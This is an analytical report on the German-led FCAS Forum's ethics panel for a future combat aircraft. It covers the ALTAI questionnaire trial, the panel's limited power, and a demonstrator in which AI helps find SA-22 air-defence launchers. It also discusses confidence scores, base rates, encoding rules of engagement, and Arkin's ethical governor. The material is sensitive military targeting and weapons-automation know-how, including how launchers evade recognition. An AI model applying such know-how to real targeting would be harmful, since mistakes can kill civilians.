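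Azzano and colleagues tried the questionnaire on target detection, recognition and identification, where software labels the trucks. They covered two of the seven chapters, transparency and accountability, and found about 90% of the questions "totally applicable". They wrote comments and recommendations for every question, but Airbus published a shortened version of the paper without them.

The result is useful because it suggests that these two chapters of a questionnaire for AI in general are mostly relevant to a weapon system, which was not guaranteed. But the figure describes only the questionnaire, not any recognition software. The engineers also decided for themselves what counted as applicable, and another team might have counted differently.

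Applicable questions also have to be turned into design requirements. The question about independent audits, for example, clearly applies to software that proposes targets, but Airbus could answer it with a yes, a no or a promise. To turn it into a requirement, somebody has to decide what an auditor would need to see and whether military secrecy allows it. The result might be that each carrier shall store the sensor image, the label and the software version behind every proposed target for thirty days (an invented figure), which a tester can check. The original question doesn't determine the storage period or the list of records, so a team could find all 131 questions applicable and still have no requirements for the specification.

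The paper's summary reported "full applicability of ALTAI", which is more than a trial of two chapters can show. The slides made the narrower claim that the engineers had "partially applied" it. The chapters left for later include human agency and oversight, which comes closest to meaningful human control, and technical robustness, which covers whether the label on the trucks is likely to be right. The questions on diversity and non-discrimination may be harder to apply to a search for military vehicles. The 90% figure therefore can't be assumed to hold for the whole list.

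The authors considered the work unfinished. They wanted the engineers responsible for target recognition to repeat the exercise, and specialists to learn how to turn an assessment into precise design recommendations. They were still unsure whether the list needed a version for defence.

### Situations the engineers left open

Azzano and colleagues ended with a list of unsolved problems. Several concern what an uncrewed aircraft should do in particular situations. These are closer to requirements than the questionnaire is, because someone has to make a decision about each one.

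Jamming could cut the data link after the pilot has confirmed the strike on the trucks, forty seconds before the carrier is due to release its missile. If the confirmation remains valid, the pilot can no longer call off the strike if a school bus arrives. If it lapses when the link is lost, the enemy can stop any strike by jamming the link at the right moment. Designers could let the confirmation expire after a set time, but they would need to know how quickly the scene can change.

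On the way to the village, a scout might discover a target of opportunity, such as a missile launcher that nobody had planned to attack. No lawyer would have reviewed the target, and the pilot would never have seen the place. The system therefore needs rules on whether the pilot may approve the strike alone and what the display must show before the pilot does so.

Recovering an armed carrier involves risk to civilians as well as work for the ground crew. A carrier whose attack has been called off flies home with a live missile, and the carrier may be damaged or short of fuel. Somebody has to decide in advance which areas it may cross and where it should come down if it can't reach the base.

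Other problems on the list are harder to solve through the design of a single aircraft. Faster decisions may escalate a conflict because each side sees that it has less time to act. An enemy can mislead even very good algorithms with traditional espionage and deception, and political leaders may give an AI's conclusions too much weight.

At the launch event, Sauer had warned that fighting at machine speed carries a real risk of escalation at machine speed, and he wanted people to act as "circuit breakers", according to FlightGlobal. The FCAS Forum's *Protocol of the working-group on the responsible use of technologies* (2020) records that five months later, Grohs suggested to the panel that designers might build in interruption points at which the system challenges a decision. The panel existed to turn worries like Sauer's into design features, but the white paper does not specify where the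 interruption points should go.

### "No ethics by design"

The engineers presented their paper to the panel on 30 April 2021. One participant, unnamed in the minutes, objected that the questionnaire was so general that it applied as much to Facebook and similar platforms as to self-driving cars. The FCAS Forum's *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility, Minutes of the Meeting* (2021) record the conclusion: "No 'ethics by design' can be derived from this."

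The objection is largely right. If a social network and a combat aircraft can both pass the same questions, an engineer cannot learn from the answers how to build either. A general list can still help a team notice something it has forgotten, such as a way for outsiders to audit the system, and the participant accepted that ALTAI could help in this way.

The proposed remedy was to examine individual use cases in detail with everyone they concern, including operators and pilots. A pilot, for example, can tell the designers how much attention they can spare for a sensor image while flying under fire, which questionnaires for software developers don't cover. The analysis should lead to both an organisational and a technical design. The group would then give the engineers clear ethical design requirements, as standards, in a kind of "ethics roadmap".

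Others at the meeting said the scenarios should specify the surroundings, including whether civilians are likely to be there. They also said the panel should allow for at least two major technological leaps before FCAS entered service, so a design fitted to the AI of 2021 would soon be out of date. Finally, examining one machine at a time would not be enough, because AI would be spread across the fighter, the carriers and the combat cloud. This last condition is hard to meet because a use case must be narrow to be useful, but some failures appear only when several subsystems work together.

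The organisers had already prepared a first detailed case, the search for a mobile air-defence launcher, and presented a sketch of it at the same meeting.

### A panel that could only propose

Sarah Spiekermann, a Vienna professor who had presented a method called value-based engineering to the panel in October 2020, worried about how companies use ethics. She told the members that firms were desperately looking for principles they could sell to the press, and wondered whether such industry lists of principles served ethics at all. Critics often call it "ethics washing" when a company uses ethical debate to win acceptance for a product without changing it.

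The FCAS Forum was open to that suspicion because the manufacturer had convened it. Airbus asked it to "define and propose" ethical and legal guard rails, but the panel's founding documents gave it no power to refuse a function or delay a contract, so its proposals could be ignored. Its existence could still reassure the public. FlightGlobal reported the launch as an independent process that Germany had initiated, with Airbus among the participants who later supported it, whereas Airbus's press release said that the company and Fraunhofer had created the panel.

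The most detailed criticism from civil society came from Christoph Marischka. In early 2023, he wrote for the Informationsstelle Militarisierung, an anti-militarist association in Tübingen, that the panel had already taken a clear position in favour of AI in future weapons. In *Luftkampfsystem FCAS*, a longer study published that December, Marischka (2023) accepted that the panel seriously wanted to keep people involved in decisions to kill and to guarantee this through the design, and he did not use the term "ethics washing". But he doubted that the panel would prevail if this meant losing a tactical advantage for the aircraft, given the project's expense and long planning horizon.

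Marischka also thought that the panel was doing arms control a disservice by working towards a very broad definition of human control and a narrow one of autonomous weapons. Bossong, Koch and the air force general Ansgar Rieks had called the term "autonomous weapon systems" deliberately misleading. The organisers' own writing supports the criticism about human control, since the view Keisinger and Koch set out would count a good deal of automation as human control. They considered responsibility more fundamental than whether a human is in the loop or on the loop, and held that automated decisions can be justifiable under rules that people have set, for example when human reactions are too slow.

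The organisers replied to doubts about the panel's independence by saying that members did not have to align their positions with the interests of Airbus, Fraunhofer or their own employers, and that the format depended on critical debate. Some members did speak freely. At the launch, Ueberschär called being killed by a machine the deepest humiliation for a human being, and Sauer said it was unacceptable to delegate decisions to kill. The organisers also published the objection that the main tool used by their own engineers did not produce ethics by design. They would probably have left this out if the panel had been merely a publicity exercise.

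However, freedom to criticise the design did not in itself give the panel power over it. Hoke said that a project lasting around twenty years would be hard to carry out without a public debate, and that FCAS had to be exportable for European industry to keep up with its competitors. These were reasonable aims for a company, but they gave Airbus an interest in a panel that made the aircraft more acceptable. In *If you do without superior technologies*, a later interview in Ethics and Armed Forces, Koch and Rieks defended the technology itself, arguing that those who give it up also lose the ability to act responsibly. Their argument addresses objections to the weapon as a whole, but leaves open who has the authority to reject one of its functions.

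The best argument for the panel's influence is that some of its members had power outside it. The defence ministry's head of FCAS heard the objections in person, and his ministry could write them into a contract. A function that Airbus or the ministry changed because a member objected would be clear proof, but the minutes of October 2020 and April 2021 record none. The project was still at the concept stage, though, and there was not yet much to change.

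### Two partners mostly absent

The panel was almost entirely German, and a German contract could not determine the design of an aircraft shared with France and Spain. Brigadier General Gerald Funke, who led the programme at the defence ministry, saw the panel as a head start for Germany. "We are well in front, and can prompt discussion in France and Spain," he said at the launch.

France was holding its own discussion. Its armed forces ministry had set up an 18-member ethics committee, which first met in January 2020 and also dealt with AI. Jean-Pierre Maulny, deputy director of a French think tank, warned that the two countries had to hold the debate together, or there would be "incomprehension".

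At the October 2020 meeting, the engineers said there had been no official exchange on ethics with France or Spain. John Reyels of the German foreign ministry suggested that France might accept guidelines more readily than binding rules, and warned against handing Spain a finished product. Everyone who spoke in the discussion wanted both countries involved. One participant said that France took the subject seriously and would feel excluded if it was invited too late.

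In April 2021, the panel postponed the participation of French and Spanish officials until its autumn meeting because it did not want to begin with a video call. One Spanish officer, Colonel Luis Villar, attended in October. The FCAS Forum's lists up to March 2023 include no French official and no other Spanish one. Marischka asked why France and Spain should commit to a design that might prove weaker in combat and harder to sell. The panel had little chance to find out, since officials from the two governments hardly ever attended.

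Grohs had suggested making the neural networks modular, so that each country would load modules reflecting its own ethical rules. Three air forces could then fly the same aircraft without first agreeing on ethics. But the combat cloud would also let them carry out a single attack together. If a German carrier identifies the trucks and a French carrier fires the missile, someone still has to decide whose module applies.

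## The first worked use case: finding a mobile air-defence launcher, 2021–2022

In April 2021, the organisers sketched a use case in which an uncrewed aircraft flies ahead of the main force and searches for the Russian Pantsir-S1, which NATO calls the SA-22 Greyhound. The Pantsir-S1 is a truck that carries a radar, cannons and anti-aircraft missiles. Air forces want to find such launchers before they send crewed aircraft into range. Koch and Grohs (2022) report in *„Ethics-by-design“ für FCAS* that the panel decided to build a simulator around the search.

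Since then, Ukrainian forces have regularly found and destroyed these launchers, as Channel 24's *Російський зенітний "Панцир" проти українських дронів* reported. In November 2026, a Ukrainian drone regiment released a video of one that burned completely after an attack drone hit it, according to Militarnyi's *Raid Regiment Destroyed Russian Pantsir-S1 Air Defense System* (2026).

### The search near Affoltern

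The organisers presented the full version in October 2021 and set it around the Swiss town of Affoltern am Albis. In the FCAS Forum's *FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator* (2021), the force must destroy an enemy power relay station. Two SA-22 batteries already protect the station, and two more are in nearby villages. A drone with a camera turret circles high above.

While the drone watches, the third battery moves to a farm and the fourth to a position opposite a motorway. Two military convoys cross the area as distractions. One draws attention away from the battery arriving from the north, and the other passes on the motorway just as the battery from the south arrives. Only the first battery stays still throughout. The operator has to assess as many vehicles as possible before the enemy detects the drone and shoots it down.

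According to the slides, the launcher has a missile range of 20 to 40 kilometres and a radar range of 40 to 75 kilometres. It takes about five minutes to get ready to fire. Once ready, it launches a missile 4 to 6 seconds after acquiring a target, and it can attack four targets at once.

Designers would have to check these figures before relying on them. Militarnyi puts the missile range of the Pantsir-S1 at no more than 20 kilometres. A drone kept 40 kilometres away instead of 20 gets roughly a quarter as many pixels of each truck from the same camera, which makes recognition much harder. The five minutes probably include setting up after a move. The Russian defence ministry claims that a crew already on standby needs ten seconds to switch to combat mode, according to Mail.ru's *«Панцирь-С» уничтожил беспилотник ВСУ в зоне ответственности группировки «Запад»*.

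### What looks like a launcher

From the air, an SA-22 looks like a heavy four-axle truck with something on its back. So do many construction vehicles and many of the searching force's own trucks. The crew can pull a tarpaulin over the weapons or change the camouflage, and the superstructure may look different on the road than in firing position.

Even the truck underneath varies. Russia mostly uses a KamAZ, while the United Arab Emirates ordered the system on a German MAN chassis. Channel 24 also describes newer versions on armoured and tracked vehicles, and an Arctic one without cannons. Software trained to recognise the launcher by four axles and a pair of cannons would miss some of these versions.

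Different mistakes by the software endanger different people. If it labels a construction truck as a launcher, the truck's driver may die. If it labels one of the force's own trucks as a launcher, the force may kill its own soldiers. If it misses a real launcher, the pilot may be shot down.

In April, somebody asked whether it made sense to rely on optical signals alone when the opponent could cover the launcher with a tarpaulin. The presenters replied that they were considering combining the images with signals intelligence, the interception of radio and radar emissions. That would help find a launcher whose radar is on. But the Pantsir's crew can also follow a target with television and thermal cameras, without running the search radar all the time, so a careful crew may leave few emissions to intercept. A year and a half later, the FCAS Forum's *AG Technical Responsibility Meeting Protocol*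 (2022) still recorded that clever concealment could deceive the recognition software.

### The machine sorts, the person resolves doubts

The panel proposed that the machine recognise many objects, sort them into categories and present the results, which would take people much longer. A person would then resolve what remained ambiguous. The German air force had confirmed that finding the launchers in this scenario without AI was hopeless, according to the October minutes of the FCAS Forum (2021).

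*Elements of an Ethical AI Demonstrator for Responsibly Designing Defence Systems* (Koch, 2022) broke the operator's role into steps. The operator can enlarge the image of an object, see which parts of the object the software relied on, and ask which sensor "tipped the scales" towards a hostile classification. The operator can also check the rules of engagement, as far as software can help with this. Koch wanted users to search both with and without AI so that the results could be compared.

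The operator's buttons changed between the two meetings. In the April slides, the FCAS Forum's *FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator* (2021), the operator could choose "Engage" or "Ignore", or press "Review" first. In October, the choices included "Confirm", "Reject" and "Investigate". This is an improvement, whether or not the designers made it for ethical reasons, because "Engage" combines a judgement about what the vehicle is with a decision to attack it, whereas "Confirm" can simply mean that the label is right.

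Objects that are hard for the software to identify are often hard for people too, which weakens the division of work between them. A tarpaulin hides the cannons from both. A person may still do better by using context, for example by noticing that the truck left a quarry with an excavator behind it, but a display that shows only a close-up of the truck removes that context. The operator also cannot correct a mistake that is not shown on the screen, such as a launcher that the software classified as a harmless truck. In October 2022 the panel was still asking how a system could meaningfully hand over to a person in case of doubt.

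### Thirty seconds or three

The April sketch gave the operator 30 seconds to decide. One participant called this very unrealistic in an aeroplane, where the window is usually 3 to 5 seconds. Another thought it rather unlikely that a pilot could give five minutes of undivided attention to a development on the ground. Others expected flying to take up less of the operator's time in FCAS than it does today, but that would help only if the enemy also allowed more time.

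Changes to the cockpit alone cannot meet a requirement that the pilot have 30 seconds, because the enemy controls when the missile is fired. If a launcher is ready and has just acquired the fighter, a pilot who takes 3 to 5 seconds to decide will finish at about the moment of launch. The panel therefore concluded that the system's design had to give the operator more time. According to the FCAS Forum, the operator would have the lead time and information that meaningful human control requires if satellites and other sensors collected data, and software processed it, sooner.

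Suppose a satellite image from the morning shows an empty farmyard. Around noon the drone detects the third battery on the road, and a ground station follows it to the farm. When the trucks stop, about 300 seconds remain until they can fire. If the images take 20 seconds to arrive, and a specialist needs 90 seconds to identify the vehicles and look for people in the yard, the result can reach the pilot with about three minutes to spare. The pilot's last few seconds then have to cover only what has changed since the specialist looked. (The delays are invented.)

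The requirement has now become several requirements for other parts of the system, covering how often a sensor revisits each place, how quickly the link delivers an image and how many specialists are on duty. Most of these are early choices that are hard to change later.

There is no five-minute warning, however, if a launcher has waited under a tarpaulin since the night before with its crew on standby. Information also goes out of date. In the scenario, two vehicles of the second battery change position after the search begins. And if the specialist is on the ground, jamming can cut contact between the person who studied the farm and the person who approves the strike. The designers need a rule for what the pilot may still do in such cases, with only a few seconds and an unreviewed image.

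### The dispute over 83%

In October the screen showed four objects with scores of 62, 65, 70 and 83%. The highest score was for a truck labelled "SA22", with boxes around its radar and cannon. The discussion soon turned to what an operator should do with such a score.

One participant said that rules of engagement would never set a clear percentage for confirming a target. The operator has to be sure, decide whether that means 70 or 80%, and take legal responsibility for the decision. Somebody replied that, from an operator's point of view, every such choice rests on probability even without AI, because one can never be certain under stress or in fog. In a third comment, someone warned that 80% is high for some observers and low for others.

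These positions are compatible. Pilots have always had to judge whether uncertain evidence is good enough, but they used to do so without a figure on the screen that looks like the answer. Replacing the figures with words would not help much. Koch cites military reporting terms under which "likely" covers 30 to 90%, so all four objects on the screen would be "likely" launchers. He also sees a danger in fixing a threshold, since a cut-off of 98% might imply that attacking two civilians in 100 attacks is acceptable.

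Experiments suggest that statements of confidence influence people. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly from the shape of its wings and tail. The cadets then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. They did so in 8.5% of cases when told the adviser had been extensively tested, but in only 4.6% when told it was still in testing. A comparison group of 702 young people from nine countries hardly reacted to the description.

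Kahn and colleagues read this as a sign that the cadets' trust was well calibrated. That is plausible as a real-life habit, because tested systems usually are better. But in the experiment, right and wrong advice came at random under both descriptions, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more reliable than the other. The result also shows that a reassuring label can sway trained people even when it has no bearing on reliability. A survey of cadets can't show how strongly such a label would affect pilots in combat.

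Low AI confidence scores can also slow users down. In a breast-cancer study, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), users who saw a low score agreed with the AI less often and took longer over the diagnosis. Both responses are desirable in a doctor, but a pilot with four seconds to decide cannot take longer. Showing the pilot an honest confidence score therefore conflicts with the short deadline, unless somebody examines the doubtful objects earlier.

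### Why one alarm in three may be real

The number on the screen can also mislead for a purely arithmetical reason. In an invented example, 10 of the 1,000 heavy trucks in the area are launchers. The software detects 95% of the launchers and raises a false alarm for 2% of the other trucks.

- Alarms for launchers: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- Alarms for other trucks: 990 × 0.02 = 19.8
- Share of alarms that are real: 9.5 / (9.5 + 19.8) ≈ 0.32

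Only about one alarm in three is a launcher, even though the software rarely misclassifies any single truck, because there are 99 other trucks for every launcher. If the manufacturer had tested the same software on equal numbers of both, 98% of its alarms would have been correct (0.95 / 0.97). An air force that relied on that test when buying the software would get far more false alarms over the motorway than it expected.

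The share of alarms that are real also differs within one mission. If 10 of 50 heavy vehicles near the power station are launchers, 92% of the alarms there are real, but the operator sees the same label in both places.

A score of 83% for one truck is a different quantity from any of these shares. It should be read as a probability only if engineers have checked that, among many trucks with this score, about 83% turn out to be launchers. Even then, the result holds only for a similar mix of vehicles. One of the October replies made nearly this point when it said that the display had to make clear how confident the AI was and how consistent this was with reality.

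The display should therefore show the operator how often similar alarms have been correct in comparable surroundings, for instance "about 1 in 3 on roads with civilian traffic". It should also show the most likely alternative, such as a construction truck, and any checks not yet made. If no comparable tests exist, it should show the reliability as unknown, not as a precise number.

A second sensor can considerably reduce false alarms. If signals intelligence confirms 90% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones, and its errors are independent of the camera's, the system would confirm 8.55 launchers and about one other truck, so about 90% of the confirmed targets would be real. But the expected number of missed launchers would rise from 0.5 to 1.45, and a good decoy with a radio transmitter might deceive both sensors at once.

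*Meaningful human control and complex human machine assemblages*, an article by critics of FCAS in the journal Ethics and Armed Forces, examines this scenario and raises this trade-off. A low threshold for highlighting targets causes more false alarms, and a high one misses more real launchers. The article calls the choice of threshold arbitrary. It need not be, if somebody decides how many false alarms are worth accepting to find one more launcher and takes responsibility for that decision. But this is a moral choice, and an engineer should not have to make it alone while tuning the software.

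The same critics argued that operators who check every object lose most of the speed that automation offers, while those who don't must trust the system. With the invented figures, checking 1,000 trucks for 30 seconds each would take more than eight hours, while checking only the 29 alarms would take about 15 minutes, so operators would keep most of that speed. But 15 minutes is three times as long as a launcher needs to get ready, so one operator could not check all the alarms in time, though three might.

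A team can measure how many alarms one person can handle. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) describes an experiment in which 28 people classified objects on a simulated radar display. The researchers estimated how often people detected real threats and how often they raised false alarms at four workloads, from 6 to 15. An FCAS team could run the same test with trucks and set the limit on alarms where performance starts to fall.

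### A launcher is not yet a lawful target

Somebody at the October meeting pointed out that the scenario mixed up detecting a vehicle with discriminating, in the legal sense, between civilian and military targets. The presenters agreed that their AI helped with classification only, and that discrimination was harder.

An enemy air-defence launcher is a military objective, so correctly identifying an SA-22 settles most of the question of distinction, provided the launcher is the enemy's. Even a certain "SA22" label does not settle proportionality. The third battery is at a farm and the fourth is opposite a motorway, so the expected harm to civilians depends on who is at home, how heavy the traffic is and which weapon the force uses.

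The October screen had a field marked "RoE", for rules of engagement, beside the score, and the critics describe a green tick next to it. A pilot in a hurry could take that tick to mean that the strike is lawful. Software might have checked only whether the truck is outside a prohibited zone. (How much of the rules one can write into software became a subject of its own for the panel.)

The minutes also show how easily a wrong rule could get into a design. They record, as a definition, that one may not attack a person who carries no weapon, which misstates humanitarian law. Forces may generally attack unarmed enemy soldiers unless, for example, the soldiers have surrendered or are wounded, and a farmer with a hunting rifle is not a target merely because of the rifle. An engineer who used the minutes as a specification would have trained the software to look for the wrong thing. The members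 themselves suggested inviting military legal advisers with operational experience.

### The missing problem statement

Towards the end of the October meeting, participants complained that the scenario lacked some basic explanations. They asked exactly what the ethical challenge was and what process had produced the problem statement. They also wanted to know which military capability the scenario was meant to show, why AI was the preferred tool, and how well the job could be done without it.

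The organisers had partly answered the last point by citing the air force's judgement that the search was hopeless without AI. They explained their choice of scenario only by saying that they had wanted a concrete example and had discussed it with the air force. In their slides, they called automatic target recognition a "highly probable" use of AI, which suggests that they started from a likely technology and looked for the ethical issues afterwards.

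The complaint was justified. The scenario's most contestable target is probably the power station, because such installations often supply homes and hospitals as well as armed forces. The slides take its destruction as given and focus entirely on the launchers, which are among the easier targets to justify. Starting with the question of who could be harmed might have led to the power station as the use case instead.

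Still, the scenario contains a serious ethical problem, even if nobody had written it down. An operator has seconds to take responsibility for a judgement based on evidence that software has selected, and a mistake in either direction can kill someone. This problem is specific enough to derive requirements from. The author, not the panel, derived the requirements in the table, and all their figures are invented.

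| Problem in the scenario | Requirement | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Similar trucks, tarpaulins, different chassis | The software shall detect at least 90% of launchers, covered or uncovered, on every known chassis, and raise false alarms for at most 2% of construction trucks and 2% of friendly trucks. | Any single group misses its limit, even if the average is good |
| Three to five seconds in the cockpit | For launchers seen arriving, the system shall deliver a specialist's assessment to the pilot at least 60 seconds before the launcher can fire, in 95% of runs. | More than 5% of simulated runs deliver it later or not at all |
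| Too many alarms for one person | The system shall not refer more objects to an operator than the number at which operators still reject 90% of planted false targets. | Operators at the permitted workload reject fewer than 90% |
| A score that people misread | Beside each score, the display shall state how often such alarms were right in comparable surroundings, or that this is unknown. | The stated share differs from the share in a new test by more than ten percentage points, or more than one operator in ten misstates it |
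| A label mistaken for permission | Confirming a vehicle's type shall not release a weapon. Release shall require a separate approval, with the current estimate of civilian harm on the display. | Any sequence of inputs releases a weapon without that approval |
| Doubt, silence or a lost link | If sensors disagree, the operator does not answer or the link fails, the system shall treat the object as unconfirmed and keep observing it where possible. | A single object becomes "confirmed" without an operator's input |

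## Which legal rules can be written into the system, 2022–2026

The "RoE" field on the launcher scenario's screen could work only if software can check at least some rules of engagement. In his 2022 paper, Koch tried to work out which ones, using comments by the lawyer Tassilo Singer. Engineers can express some rules as criteria and thresholds, such as a zone that an aircraft must not enter, or a minimum probability that a person is a combatant, below which the system cannot attack automatically. Other rules, mainly proportionality, require somebody to weigh one value against another, and Koch saw no technology that could help with such decisions.

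He expected that engineers could translate a large part of the rules for carrying out a mission. They could then test the translated rules in simulators and on real aircraft, and outside auditors could check the result. He also wanted a lock that blocks all automatic use of weapons if anybody tampers with the controls, until someone releases it with a special key. A checklist from the US Naval Postgraduate School includes a similar question about whether lethal functions can stay disabled in peacetime until an accountable authority sends a verifiable signal. Researchers at the school wrote such questions so that procurement staff could easily turn them into "shall" statements.

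As a first step, Koch proposed an assistant that would check the simple rules and show its reasons, while a person handled the complex ones. The assistant might take over more as operators came to trust it. This fits poorly with his thesis that proportionality requires a value judgement no algorithm can make, because operators' trust would not make the software able to make that judgement.

### What a threshold commits a force to

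The military reporting scale that Koch cites uses "possibly" for anything below 30%, "likely" for 30 to 90%, and "probable" for anything above 90%. A designer could therefore require that the system never propose an attack unless the identification is at least "probable". Koch objects that a cut-off of 98% might mean accepting attacks on two civilians in 100, and the same objection applies to any such rule.

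Two in 100 is an upper limit on the share of mistaken targets, and it holds only if the scores are accurate. If the attacked objects score 99.5% on average, one in 200 will be a mistake. If the scores are inflated, for instance because real launchers are rare in the area, the share could be much higher. A threshold for identification also sets no limit on civilian deaths, because one wrongly identified bus may have thirty people in it.

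Pilots who work without a threshold also make mistakes, and nobody has recorded how often. A minimum score can therefore be a useful safeguard, as long as nobody treats it as sufficient. Humanitarian law sets no percentage, and under the duty of precaution, a score of 98% would not excuse a pilot who had time to check again but didn't.

Singer's article in *Künstlich-intelligente Maschinen* (Färber, Singer and colleagues, 2022), a collection for a German lawyers' congress, is stricter and rules out giving human lives any numerical value. He cites the judgment in which Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down hijacked airliners. The judgment supports his moral point better than his legal one, because the case was not about war and the law of war permits, within limits, attacks that are expected to kill civilians.

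Armed forces have also used numbers while leaving the judgement to people. In US doctrine, a "non-combatant casualty value" has been the number of expected civilian casualties above which a strike needs a more senior commander's approval. Software can apply this rule as easily as a forbidden zone, because the number determines only who decides. Harm below the number isn't necessarily acceptable, since even one expected death may be excessive if the target is a single parked lorry. Staff may, however, come to treat the number as an allowance for civilian casualties.

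### Distinction in two steps

Distinction looks easier to translate, and Singer used it as his test case. He split it into two steps. The attacker first detects objects and sorts them by a criterion fixed beforehand, then treats the groups differently, attacking only military objectives. The rule obliges the parties to a conflict to make sure that the sorting happens, but it doesn't require a human to do it. Recognition software already does something like the first step when it separates tanks from cars.

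The law also defines some military objectives by their use or purpose. A barn becomes a military objective if soldiers store ammunition in it, although it looks the same from the air. Singer thought current models lacked the understanding of context, and perhaps of law, needed to identify such objectives, and that no suitable training data existed. He therefore recommended recognition software only for particular tasks, such as telling combat vehicles from other vehicles, and concluded that a weapon that allowed no human intervention would be unlawful in every scenario.

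He worked on data and AI for defence at the consultancy Capgemini, so he had no professional reason to exaggerate the difficulty. He also thought the obligation to take precautions might require using AI if the software demonstrably spared civilians and using it were reasonable.

### Does the machine have to understand the rule?

In October 2022, the panel discussed whether an AI must understand a legal rule or only behave in line with it. The minutes of the FCAS Forum record no answer. They also leave open how detailed a catalogue of permitted decisions should be, given that more detail reduces flexibility.

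Testers can observe whether a system conforms to a rule, but understanding the rule matters in situations they didn't test. Suppose the rule protects vehicles marked with a red cross, and software reliably detects red crosses. If mud covers the cross on an ambulance, the software has no basis for holding fire. A person who knows why ambulances are protected might still recognize it from the stretcher beside it.

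The Patriot air-defence system's automation contributed to a fatal accident in March 2003, contrary to a claim at the meeting that it had raised no significant issues in 30 years. A Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq and killed both crew members, after the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile. The software followed its programmed criteria, but they were so broad that the Tornado's flight matched them.

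Road rules raise the same problem. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) describes an attempt to write Britain's Highway Code as logic that both people and automated cars can read, starting with the rules on junctions. Explicit prohibitions and obligations translated well, but most other rules describe how a good driver behaves, and these needed extra rules to supply common sense. For example, a car can check whether it has stopped behind the line, but whether a gap in the traffic is safe depends on the speed of the other cars, the rain and whether there is a cyclist behind a van.

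For a rule with clear criteria, conformity is probably enough, as long as people who understand the rule choose the criteria and watch for cases that don't fit. Singer proposed an "equivalence test" to examine this. Reviewers would compare AI-assisted decisions with decisions made by people alone, in simulated cases that include clear violations and borderline ones. The clear violations would make a good test. Lawyers disagree about the borderline cases, so reviewers would need several human answers to each one before they could call the AI's contribution an outlier.

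### Sorting the rules of one mission

The strike on the two trucks shows how the sorting might work. The ten rules below, with all their figures, are invented.

| Rule in the mission order | Who applies it | Test, or reason why software cannot decide |
|---|---|---|
| No weapon may land within 300 metres of the clinic. | Software checks | Testers place targets on both sides of the limit and jam satellite navigation. Any release that could land inside is a failure. |
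| Attack only between 06:00 and 09:00. | Software checks | Testers send approvals seconds before 09:00 and set the carrier's clock wrong. Any impact outside the period is a failure. |
| Two kinds of sensor must have identified the trucks. | Software checks | Testers feed one camera's image in through two channels. The system fails if it counts the image twice. |
| The named commander must have approved this target in the last two minutes. | Software checks | Testers replay old approvals and send some for other targets or from other officers. Accepting a single one is a failure. |
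| Hold fire if civilians are near the trucks. | Software flags | Cameras show people in the yard but not those indoors, and clothing may not reveal who is a civilian. |
| Do not attack anyone who is surrendering. | Software flags | Raised hands or a white cloth can mean other things, and a soldier may surrender without either. |
| Do not attack the barn unless the enemy is using it. | Software flags | Software can report soldiers going in and out, but not what they are doing there. |
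| Civilian harm must not be excessive. | Commander decides | Somebody has to compare lives with a military advantage. |
| Wait, or use a smaller weapon, if that is feasible. | Commander decides | Software can list the options, but the risk of waiting depends on the rest of the battle. |
| Attack only if it still serves the purpose of the mission. | Commander decides | The enemy staff may have left the trucks an hour ago. |

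Even the simplest rule has to allow for error. Suppose the trucks are 340 metres from the clinic on the map, their position is uncertain by 25 metres, and the weapon can miss by 20. The software has to subtract both errors, which leaves 340 − 25 − 20 = 295 metres, and block the strike even though the map shows the trucks outside the limit.

The four checks should only be able to block a strike. The display should show "4 checks passed, 6 rules open" instead of the launcher scenario's green tick. Testers can measure how often the software fails to flag a surrendering soldier, but even if that rate is low, the pilot should not treat the absence of a flag as proof that nobody is surrendering.

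A commander can make a rule easier to write into the system by making it stricter. "No strike while anyone is visible within 200 metres, except at the trucks" requires no weighing of lives, and software can apply much of it. But the stricter rule also forbids some lawful strikes, and it still doesn't protect a family indoors, because they aren't visible.

### Arkin's governor and its critics

The idea of putting such checks between a decision and a weapon predates FCAS. In a 2009 book, the American roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that intercepts every attack an armed robot is about to make. It holds a list of prohibitions and obligations taken from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. The governor keeps the weapon locked unless the attack breaks none of the prohibitions and at least one obligation requires it.

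Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, return to a test case from the book. An uncrewed aircraft may attack enemy forces within marked "kill zones". In one of them it finds a convoy, with a hospital to its west, an apartment building to its north and a lone taxi to its south. The governor can check the zone and look up the hospital on a list of protected sites, but it can only estimate how many people are at home in the apartments.

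Arkin's design also calculated proportionality, which goes further than Koch's thesis allows. The governor searched for a weapon and an aim point that kept expected civilian harm below a limit, and this limit rose with the target's military importance. Choosing the limit is then the moral judgement, and somebody has to make it before the mission, without having seen the taxi.

Critics hold that the governor fails earlier, because distinction itself requires context. Three green lorries may be a supply convoy, or they may carry refugees who found them abandoned. If recognition software labels them "convoy", every later check can work perfectly and the attack will still be wrong. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) argues more generally that a system can technically follow orders and still do things that people would consider inappropriate. Arkin has long replied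 that soldiers make such mistakes too, often out of fear, whereas a robot can hold fire because it need not protect its own life. That is a good argument for building a governor into a weapon that a force would use anyway, but it doesn't show that the governor can recognise the refugees.

*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) studies how a simulated weapon system could weight force protection against proportionality. It assumes trusted target recognition and reliable scores for both attributes. These assumptions are fair simplifications for a study of weights, but Koch and Singer thought nobody could build a reliable score for proportionality.

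### What ASIMOV set out to measure

In 2024, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA began a programme called ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values). It is meant to produce numerical benchmarks for how ethically difficult a situation is and how ready a given autonomous weapon is to deal with it. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible." According to DARPA (2024), the programme develops neither weapons nor the software that controls them. Seven organisations received contracts, including Lockheed Martin, the software company Kitware and the University of New South Wales.

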